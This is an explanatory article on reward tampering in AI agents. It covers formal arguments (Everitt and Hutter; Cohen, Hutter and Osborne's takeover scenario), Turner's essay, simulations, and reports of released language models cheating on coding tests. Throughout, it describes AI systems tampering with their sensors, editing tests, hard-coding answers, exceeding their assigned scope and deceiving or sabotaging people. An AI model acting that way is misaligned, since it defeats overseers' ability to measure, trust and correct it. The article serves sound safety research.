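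### Reward as evidence

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter build a value learner whose evidence is an ordinary reward signal. A person with the true utility function looks at the state $s$ of the world and gives it a reward equal to its utility. The agent may have interfered with the channel, so the reward $r$ that it receives can differ from the one the person gave. The agent has two sets of probabilities. $B$ predicts what will happen, including what reward the agent will see. $C$ gives the weight of each candidate utility function $u$, and updates it as though every reward were genuine. To value an action, the agent first works out what a state would be worth after a given reward, averaging over the candidates:

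$$\bar u(s,r) = \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

It then averages that figure over the states and rewards it expects:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r \bar u(s,r)\,B(r \mid s)$$

This formula reduces to the one for a reading-based agent, even though it scores states as an outcome-based formula would. After a reward of $r$ in state $s$, the only candidates left are those with $u(s) = r$, so $\bar u(s,r)$ always equals $r$.

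This goes wrong for a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose the game, and is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, with weight 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, with weight 1/3, assigns +1. Losing therefore has an expected utility of −1/3, so the program should choose the neutral position. But it can also lose and rewire its reward sensor to show 1. Only the second function assigns 1 to a loss, so the program predicts that it will become certain of that function after seeing the reward, and it values the plan at 1.

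Like the warehouse robot that trusted its own photograph, the program allows for its tampering when it predicts the reward but not when it interprets it. Everitt and Hutter could have cured this with a full model of how each state of the sensor alters the signal, and they say so, but they doubt that designers could write one for an agent whose internal states they can't read. They restrict the agent's choices instead. It may take an action only if, in every state $s$ that the action might lead to and for every reward $r$,

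$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to seeing $r$. The right side is the probability of $r$ if the signal were accurate, which is the total weight of the candidates that give $s$ the value $r$. For a reward of 1 after the rewired loss, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/3, so the program is not allowed to take that action.

With the restriction in place, the expected later weight of each candidate equals its present weight:

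$$\sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,B(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,C(r \mid s) = C(u)$$

The first step uses the restriction, and the second is the averaging rule from the proof about tampering. The value of a permitted action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward has dropped out of the calculation, so the agent has no incentive to fake it. The agent can still learn, because a particular reward may shift the weights even though the average shift is zero. The principle comes from Armstrong's paper, which called it the conservation of expected ethics.

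The design is attractive because nobody has to list the forbidden actions. The agent only has to compare two of its own probabilities. This comparison doesn't catch everything. If the two chess hypotheses had equal weight, a device that swapped rewards of 1 and −1 would pass, because each reward would be as probable as before, and the program would learn the opposite of the truth. The program would have no incentive to install the device, and Everitt and Hutter assume that tampering rarely happens by accident. They write that the swap also passes with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but by their own definition it fails after a loss, since a reward of 1 would then have a probability of 2/3 where the condition requires 1/3.

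The paper also reports a small simulation with ten candidate functions and twenty states, some of which distorted the reward. A standard learner always went to a state that fixed its reward at the maximum. The restricted agent inferred the candidates' weights from two states that its designers knew to be honest, and in most settings it could then choose only honest states. The method therefore requires someone to identify a few honest states in advance. The theorem also covers only an agent that acts once.

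An appendix to the paper describes a harder problem. The candidate utility functions may include "utility is whatever the reward signal shows". That function matches every reward the agent will ever see, whether or not anyone has tampered with the signal, so the signal can never provide evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest leaving such functions out or giving them very little weight. To leave them out, designers must recognize them inside the agent's own representation of the world.

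### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne focus on this ambiguity in their 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, and that the number correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and an agent receives it as reward. The magic removes the usual excuse that the designers measured the wrong thing. The agent has to learn from experience what produces its reward, and two explanations fit everything it has seen:

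- the reward is the number on the box (Cohen calls this the distal model);
- the reward is the number that reaches the camera (the proximal model).

The two models have always predicted the same reward, because nothing has ever stood between the box and the camera. But they recommend very different behavior, so an agent that plans ahead has reason to find out which is right. It can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, in which reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from ever interfering. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, since people would switch off an agent they caught doing anything less. If an agent can cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million,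 it will use whatever resources that takes, including those people need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of where its reward comes from.
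2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

The first is plausible for an agent that has to master new tasks. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each, and has to work out quickly what scores points in each one. A system trained for a single narrow job could do it well without modeling where its reward comes from.

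Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It considers many models that fit its past and judges each plan by whichever reasonably plausible model predicts the worst outcome. At least one of these models will predict disaster for almost any unprecedented plan, so the agent avoids radically new actions, such as covering the lens. Cohen says the assumption is likely to hold only where nobody has made a special effort to design an agent that violates it.

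Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than "reward comes from a computer on planet Earth that is simulating a chess game". To tell the two apart, the program would need to send messages to its operators through pawn moves. An agent that works with computers and cameras already has them in its world model, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

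Designers might try to favor the distal model by covering the lens during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. But the proximal model can still fit the new data if it becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button." This makes it somewhat more complicated, while the distal model stays the same. Cohen would like people to study whether enough such changes could make an agent disregard the proximal model altogether.

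How much the fourth assumption demands can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose honest work brings the agent 0.8 per step, control of the camera would bring 1, and a test costs at most one step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of $p$ and has $N$ steps ahead of it, the test pays when

$$0.2\,p\,N > 1$$

If $p$ is 0.01, any horizon beyond 500 steps is enough. If $p$ is one in a billion, the horizon must be five billion steps, so an agent that cares only about its next few rewards won't bother. Cohen therefore considers short-sighted agents safer, but cautions that an agent that plans for one hour may still find it worthwhile to break the clock that ends the hour.

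The calculation leaves out the chance that people see the paper in front of the lens and switch the agent off. If that happens with probability $q$, the agent risks $0.8N$ to gain $0.2N$, and the test pays over a long horizon only if

$$(1-q)\,0.2\,p > 0.8\,q$$

For $p = 0.5$ the risk must be below about 11%, and for $p = 0.01$ below about 0.25%. A longer horizon no longer helps, because it raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little, which here must mean one that is unlikely to be noticed.

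The fifth assumption fails if the agent's actions are too limited. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with its operator, letting it do nothing except display text, and having it care only about rewards it gets before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from what the operator did after the door opened. The sixth assumption is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", and leaves open when, if ever, such agents will exist. Cohen thinks other advanced agents would be little protection, since the first one could offer to secure their rewards too. Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to agents only moderately more capable than today's, because they would expect people to catch them and so would behave.

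The list omits the premise that the agent tries to maximize whatever arrives through the channel, because that is part of the agent's definition. The agent learns from the sheet of paper what it will receive, which is all it needs to know to pursue high numbers, though it learns nothing about what the designers meant. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent couldn't run the test, because it can predict the number on the paper with certainty, and an untampered signal would not be so predictable. The argument is strong for agents that pursue their reward signal, but whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

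### Why a trained agent might not care about reward

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally doesn't. The essay deals mainly with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network after each action or batch of actions. In the simplest of them, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

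where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $\alpha$ for a small step size and $R$ for the reward. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. The reward appears in the update and nowhere else, so the network doesn't need to receive it, predict it or represent it in any way.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were presumably about trash and cans. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and considers pressing it. It predicts that this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and lead it to put away less trash, so pressing the button is a bad plan by its current values. The realistic agent declined to rewrite its utility function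 for the same reason, though nobody gave this robot an explicit utility function.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for wanting anything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favors wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their aim.

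Byrnes comes to a similar but more hesitant conclusion about agents that plan with a learned world model. One part of such an agent makes plans to satisfy its desires, and a simple update rule keeps editing the desires to match the reward. The rule acts only when the reward differs from what the agent expected. Suppose a child learns that candy predicts a pleasant signal, and years later learns that certain neurons produce the signal. Candy already predicts the signal, so there is no error and the rule gives the neurons no credit. Timing has the same effect if credit goes mostly to whatever came just before the reward. On the other side, Byrnes notes that the rule may favor simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* therefore leaves room for a weak drive towards reward, as one desire among many. Byrnes thinks that nearly all people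 have this weak drive, and that hardly any have a strong one that would make reward the only thing they cared about.

Neither writer claims that reward can never become the goal. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because it is defined to maximize reward. And if the trash robot hit the button early in training, while it was still trying actions at random, the update would make it hit the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it, so the conclusion depends partly on how carefully people run the training.

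The button isn't safe even if the robot is indifferent to reward. A footnote to the essay quotes Quintin Pope as saying that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop others from using it to change what the robot values. Byrnes likewise expects an agent to sabotage the part that edits its desires, unless it has come to approve of the editing. This could look like reward-seeking to an observer, even though the agent would be protecting its goal.

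### The replies

Cohen has two main answers. First, an agent that meets new tasks after training can't have all its goals fixed beforehand. To succeed at an unfamiliar video game, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to tamper with whatever it observes. Second, it would be surprising if an agent got far more reward than any person could without trying to. Cohen also points out that evolution is slow and responds only to what has actually happened. It hasn't yet adapted people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a good world model could train on such cases by imagining them before it met them.

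Part of the disagreement is verbal. Turner would say that a program wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning, and regards the two descriptions as equivalent. For Cohen, the open question is then how strongly training has biased the program towards the distal model. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between a goal as a measure of success, used to shape an agent through feedback, and a goal as a target state that the agent tries to reach. If training stops before deployment, only the second notion still applies. In an agent that goes on learning, as people do, both apply. Others reject Turner's conclusion more flatly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

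Turner has since withdrawn the 2022 essay's argument that thoughts about reward would be absent early in training, so nothing could strengthen them until other values were already in place. The argument may hold for a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. For this reason, Turner's later essay rates reward-seeking as more likely than before. It adds that a model may come to act out the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward.

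In the later essay, Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer, and says what would refute the prediction. A trained system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself and, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks, prefer getting more reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. It would also have to do this without being instructed or deliberately trained to. Finding an unintended way to pass a test doesn't count. Turner cites an experiment in which a language model very rarely altered its own reward function, but concedes that researchers have no reliable way to tell why a model acted as it did. For example, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

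Another reply is that the agent does judge plans by its present values, but those judgments may be inaccurate. Suppose the warehouse robot's learned sense of a good outcome is right about all but one plan in a thousand, and that it gives those exceptions a perfect 1. The best honest plan is worth 0.834. If the robot compares ten plans, the chance that at least one is wrongly rated is about 1%. If it compares ten thousand, it is almost certain to find a wrongly rated plan, and it will choose it. Some of the errors may involve photographs, because the robot learned what an intact crate is largely from pictures. If it chose one of those plans, it would tape over its lens because it cares about the crates and wrongly judges that this is good for them.

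An appendix to Everitt and Hutter's paper bounds the resulting loss. If changing only the condition of the sensors never alters the agent's utility function by more than $\epsilon$, the agent's estimate of any plan's value is within $\epsilon$ of what it would be with the sensors intact, so the plan it chooses is at most $2\epsilon$ worse, by that standard, than the best one available. Small errors are therefore tolerable even if they occur everywhere. The harm comes from rare large errors, which the agent is more likely to hit if it searches more thoroughly. An agent that knew about this weakness would have reason to search less hard or to distrust plans that looked too good, since by its present values a plan that only fools its judgment is worthless. But it would have to suspect the error before relying on its rating of the plan.

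### When the world model changes

Even a goal that refers to the right thing at first can stop referring to it when the agent changes its model of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses agents that are part of the world they model. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to point such an agent's goal at something in the world, and what happens to the goal when the agent revises its ideas of what the world contains. A utility function takes the items of a particular world model as its inputs. If learning replaces those items, the function can't be applied until somebody, or the agent itself, translates it.

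The heating controller's first model had a single variable for the temperature of the room. Suppose the controller learns that air forms layers, and its new model has separate variables for the temperature near the floor, near the ceiling and around the thermometer. Its utility function still refers to the old variable, which the new model doesn't contain. If the air was always well mixed in the past, all three new variables match the old one equally well. A rule that picked whichever variable had followed the readings most closely would choose the temperature around the thermometer. The controller would then have good reason to light the match, even though it never tampered with its goal and would have resisted anyone who tried to.

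The controller does better if it treats the three translations as candidates, as Dewey's value learner would. Suppose the whole room is cold, the right kind of warmth is worth 10, and using the boiler, which warms all three layers, subtracts 2, while using the match subtracts nothing. With equal weights, the match has an expected value of 10/3, or about 3.3, and the boiler has an expected value of 8. The match is better only when the air around the thermometer has a weight above 0.8. More thermometer readings can't lower that weight, so the controller needs other evidence, such as a complaint from someone with cold feet.

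## Experiments and observations of systems that can alter their own signal

Researchers could test the claim about tampering directly by training an agent with rewards based on the hidden state of a simulated world, giving it a sensor that it needs for its decisions, and letting it spoil that sensor. Most tampering experiments instead reward an agent with a signal that it can alter. These experiments show how agents trained on such a signal behave, but they can neither confirm nor refute a proof about agents that value outcomes.

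One comparison agent in the decoupled-approval experiment of Uesato and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. Its feedback could not be corrupted, because its true reward came straight from the simulator. It moved the feedback blocks in only 6% of episodes and collected an average of 14.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the standard learner. The low rate supports the claim only weakly, because this agent didn't need the blocks for anything and so had no reason to move or protect them. It also learned from a number that the simulator sent it, whereas Hibbard's agent would have had to work out from its readings how many apples it had collected.

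### Reward stored in movable blocks

The simulated room runs on *REALab*, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulators for reinforcement learning deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect. REALab instead stores it in the two movable blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones. Kumar and colleagues meant the platform as a quick check on an agent's design before anyone uses the agent where it could tamper with something important.

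An agent trained by decoupled approval is also short-sighted, since it considers only the approval for its current choice. Short-sighted agents without decoupling tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, and only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. In one recorded case, the agent threw a block and then continued its task. Decoupling lowered the rates to 6% and 12%. Most of the drop from the standard learner's 78% therefore occurred without decoupling, though Uesato and colleagues caution that short-sightedness may help less in other tasks.

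### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin with a lemma about agents that maximize an observed reward between 0 and 1. They assume that one action always produces an observed reward of 1, that the agent can take it in any state, and that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, where $r_{\text{task}}$ is below 1. With a discount of $\gamma$, manipulating the reward at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

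$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

so the agent prefers manipulation in every state and at any discount. The assumptions do nearly all the work here. If manipulation sometimes failed or cost something, or if the agent could do the task perfectly, honest work might be as good or better.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds per task with a simple policy-gradient method. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarize a news article in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by how much of their wording they shared with a reference summary. Each model trained under three conditions:

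| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summarization, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Grade inflation reached about 0.92 for self-graded summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews.

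Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55 in the honest condition, where the grade didn't affect the reward, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to the models' existing overconfidence. The scoring method may also contribute, since a decent summary can share few words with the reference and deserve a better grade than its score suggests. On the other two tasks, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative.

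In this training, whenever a grade comes out above the recent average, the update makes that grade more likely. This happens even if the model doesn't want a high grade or know that the grade sets its reward. Once nearly all grades are at the maximum, good and bad answers earn the same reward, so training no longer favors good ones. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflation as two sources of reward. But accuracy earned no reward in this condition, so Mistral may have kept a skill it had before training.

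### A reset action that was hardly worth using

For a self-grading model, awarding itself full marks is the best policy, so the incentive and the training favor the same behavior. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a case where they favor different behaviors. An agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step $t$ earns $1 - 0.9t/640$, or about 0.98 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps.

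Because this reward comes so rarely, the agent also gets an internal one, modelled on hunger. It has three needs, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5, grows slowly, and falls when the agent does the thing in question. The internal reward at each step is the fall in the agent's total drive:

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}, \qquad D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

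When these rewards are added up over an episode, everything cancels except the first drive and the last:

$$\sum_t r_t = D_0 - D_T \;\le\; 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

The agent can therefore never collect more than 0.75 in internal reward, and the same limit holds if later rewards are discounted.

Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to zero. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, this is input tampering, because it changes what the reward function reads. If the agent uses the action at the start, it gets the full 0.75. Later resets can only regain the reward it has since lost as its needs grew. If it never reaches the goal, its total reward for the episode is therefore at most 0.75, however often it resets.

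Reaching the goal is worth much more. In each of 200 grid layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, reached the goal, and was worth at least 1.46 after discounting. The reset itself adds very little. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, having the reset available raised the policy's value by 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grew.

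The trained agents did far worse than this. Metoyer used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and counted a run as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes late in training. Adding the reset action reduced the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, and in a second task from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. The agents with the reset action learned policies worth about 0.70 to 0.72, just below the limit for failure and less than half of what they could have earned.

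Metoyer calculated the best routes for an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only the seven-by-seven patch in front of them. Even with that limited view, the agents trained with the reset action could have earned roughly twice as much as they did. Agents without the reset action had the same view, and most of them solved the task with policies that were still possible when the reset action was present.

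The trained agents did not behave as if they were addicted to the reset. An agent that acts at random uses each of its seven actions 14.3% of the time. The trained agents used the reset only 6% to 10% of the time when the needs grew slowly, and 19% to 27% when they grew faster. Otherwise they behaved almost at random for the whole 600 steps or so. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, typically early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before losing it. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

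Metoyer's explanation, still untested, is that an agent acting at random already hits the reset often enough to collect nearly all the internal reward. Training then mostly adjusts the timing of the resets, and these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Charging the agent for each use of the reset had a sharp effect:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets |
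|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the smaller grid, the best policy stops using the reset when the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that PPO would keep using the reset at a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task, so the penalty worked much better than expected. With no internal reward, 11 of 20 runs solved the task. An internal reward that the agent could fill by itself was therefore worse than none, although all 20 runs succeeded with the same reward and no reset action.

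A causal diagram of this agent would contain a path from the reset action through the needs to the reward, and would correctly show that the agent may have a reason to use the action. The best policy does use it, once or twice per episode. The incentive was worth 0.012, but the agent lost nearly everything it could have earned by reaching the goal. Nobody would expect this collapse from the diagram or from an exact calculation of the incentive, because both describe the best policy and not the one that a learning algorithm will reach.

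Training can produce behavior that scores badly on the reward used in training. In runs without the reset action but with needs that grew eight times as fast, 9 out of 10 agents spent their episodes picking up and dropping the key. This relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum, and the agents earned an average reward of −0.94. On every layout they could have reached the goal and earned at least 0.97. Agents in the second task did the same early on, but nearly all stopped. Metoyer had expected the habit to carry over to that task, and this was one of the 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the experiments didn't support.

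The same gap limits how far the proof about tampering applies to trained systems. Rewarding the true outcome removes the reason to fake a reading, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy under that reward. A learner that fails to find it may still spoil its sensors by acting at random.

### A reward chosen where tampering was impossible

Metoyer had designed the internal reward by hand, which leaves open whether a better one would hold up. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used a search program to choose the reward instead. Each candidate rewarded four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The program adjusted how much each kind counted and how fast each need grew back. Two search methods together took 1,560 training runs, none of which offered a reset action.

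The reward that Metoyer selected helped agents on a task that the search had never used. Their success rate averaged 0.457 over the whole course of training, compared with 0.004 for agents that had only the task's own reward. This average is also the area under the learning curve.

Metoyer then retrained agents with the same reward on the key-and-door task, with and without a free reset action. With the action, the average fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Agents with no internal reward had averaged 0.286, though in separate runs. As in the earlier paper, the agents with the reset action collected 0.637 of a possible 0.640 in internal reward, and late in training they used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than chance.

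Before running this test, Metoyer had published a prediction that a collapse would occur, because the chosen reward would give reward for a reset at the start of an episode and nothing in the search could have penalized that. A search can only reject rewards for failures that occur in its test environments, so Metoyer recommends that those environments include any exploits designers can foresee. This doesn't help with exploits they can't foresee, which causal diagrams also leave out.

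### How often released models cheat on tests

Language models can carry the habit of exploiting rewards from one setting to another. According to Metoyer's summary of 2024 work by Carson Denison and colleagues, models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward. Since then, evaluators have seen released models exploit their tests, though no one had intended to teach them to do so.

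These experiments usually involve programming. A model has to write code that passes a set of automated tests, which act as a sensor for whether the code works. It can cheat by hard-coding the answers the tests expect, which is reward gaming, or by editing the tests or the scoring program, which is reward tampering. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) lets coding agents do both. The researchers looked for cheating by checking for edits to the test files, running additional tests hidden from the agents, and having another language model judge the work. They found explicit cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

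Most published cheating rates combine gaming and tampering. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In June 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

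The cheating was common enough to make Sol's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If METR leaves those attempts out, the estimate is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing.

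Some developers test for cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives these rates:

| Model | Impossible task | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
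| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often the same models cheat in ordinary work, because they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR report in which Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. It also cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which looked for models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and rated the behavior as severe in nearly 2% of the sessions. Comparisons between models have given conflicting results on whether the more capable ones cheat more.

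The method of detection also affects how many attempts researchers find. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR staff first looked for suspiciously high scores. When they then read every run of the affected tasks, they found many more attempts to cheat, because most failed attempts don't produce a high score. Where scores had a ceiling, they asked another model to flag suspicious runs. The score search and the model both raised many false alarms.

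A low rate can be hard to interpret as well. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the model OpenAI released in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when its task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because models can recognize that they are being tested. METR had made a similar point about Sol. It found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

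### What cheating leaves open about a model's goal

A model may edit a failing test to get a high score. It may also do so because it understood "make the tests pass" as its whole task, or because it is repeating something that worked in training, without representing scores at all. All three explanations predict the same edit, so the edit alone doesn't show which is right. This is why, in the dispute over whether trained agents value reward, Turner doesn't count unintended ways of passing a test as evidence that they do.

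A model could even value working code and still fake the test on an impossible task. If no program can pass, no test result can lead the model to a better program, so the tests have no value of information for it. It loses nothing by editing them, just as the warehouse robot lost nothing by taping over its 55% camera. People will also read the result, and the proof doesn't cover that case. If the model cares at all what they think of its work, it has a reason to fake a pass.

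Models also increase measures that they were not trained on. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, had GPT-4 revise social media posts over several rounds of feedback. The posts became more engaging and more toxic without any training between rounds. The feedback in the conversation caused this change, so the result is not evidence that training had given the model a lasting desire for engagement.

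Changing a model's instructions can test whether it cheats because it misunderstood the task. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's 2025 work in which a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Two other wordings lowered the rate to 70%. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for cheating that continues after such clear instructions, but a strong habit and a desire for a high score could explain it equally well.

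How a model interprets its own behavior may matter more than the exploit itself. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The effect was weaker when developers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, so cheating counted as following instructions. Nobody understands well why this technique works, and later research has found gaps in it.

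A 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, examined the model's goal more directly. As Rogero describes it, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users, its developers and the grading program preferred, then made the grader's preferences conflict with human instructions. The model strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. A habit of exploiting specific tests wouldn't explain this, because the model was responding to what it believed about the grader. The result is better evidence for a reading-based goal than any rate of cheating, though it concerns a single model. It also leaves open whether o3 valued the grader's approval in itself or took the grader's preferences as the best guide to what its task was.
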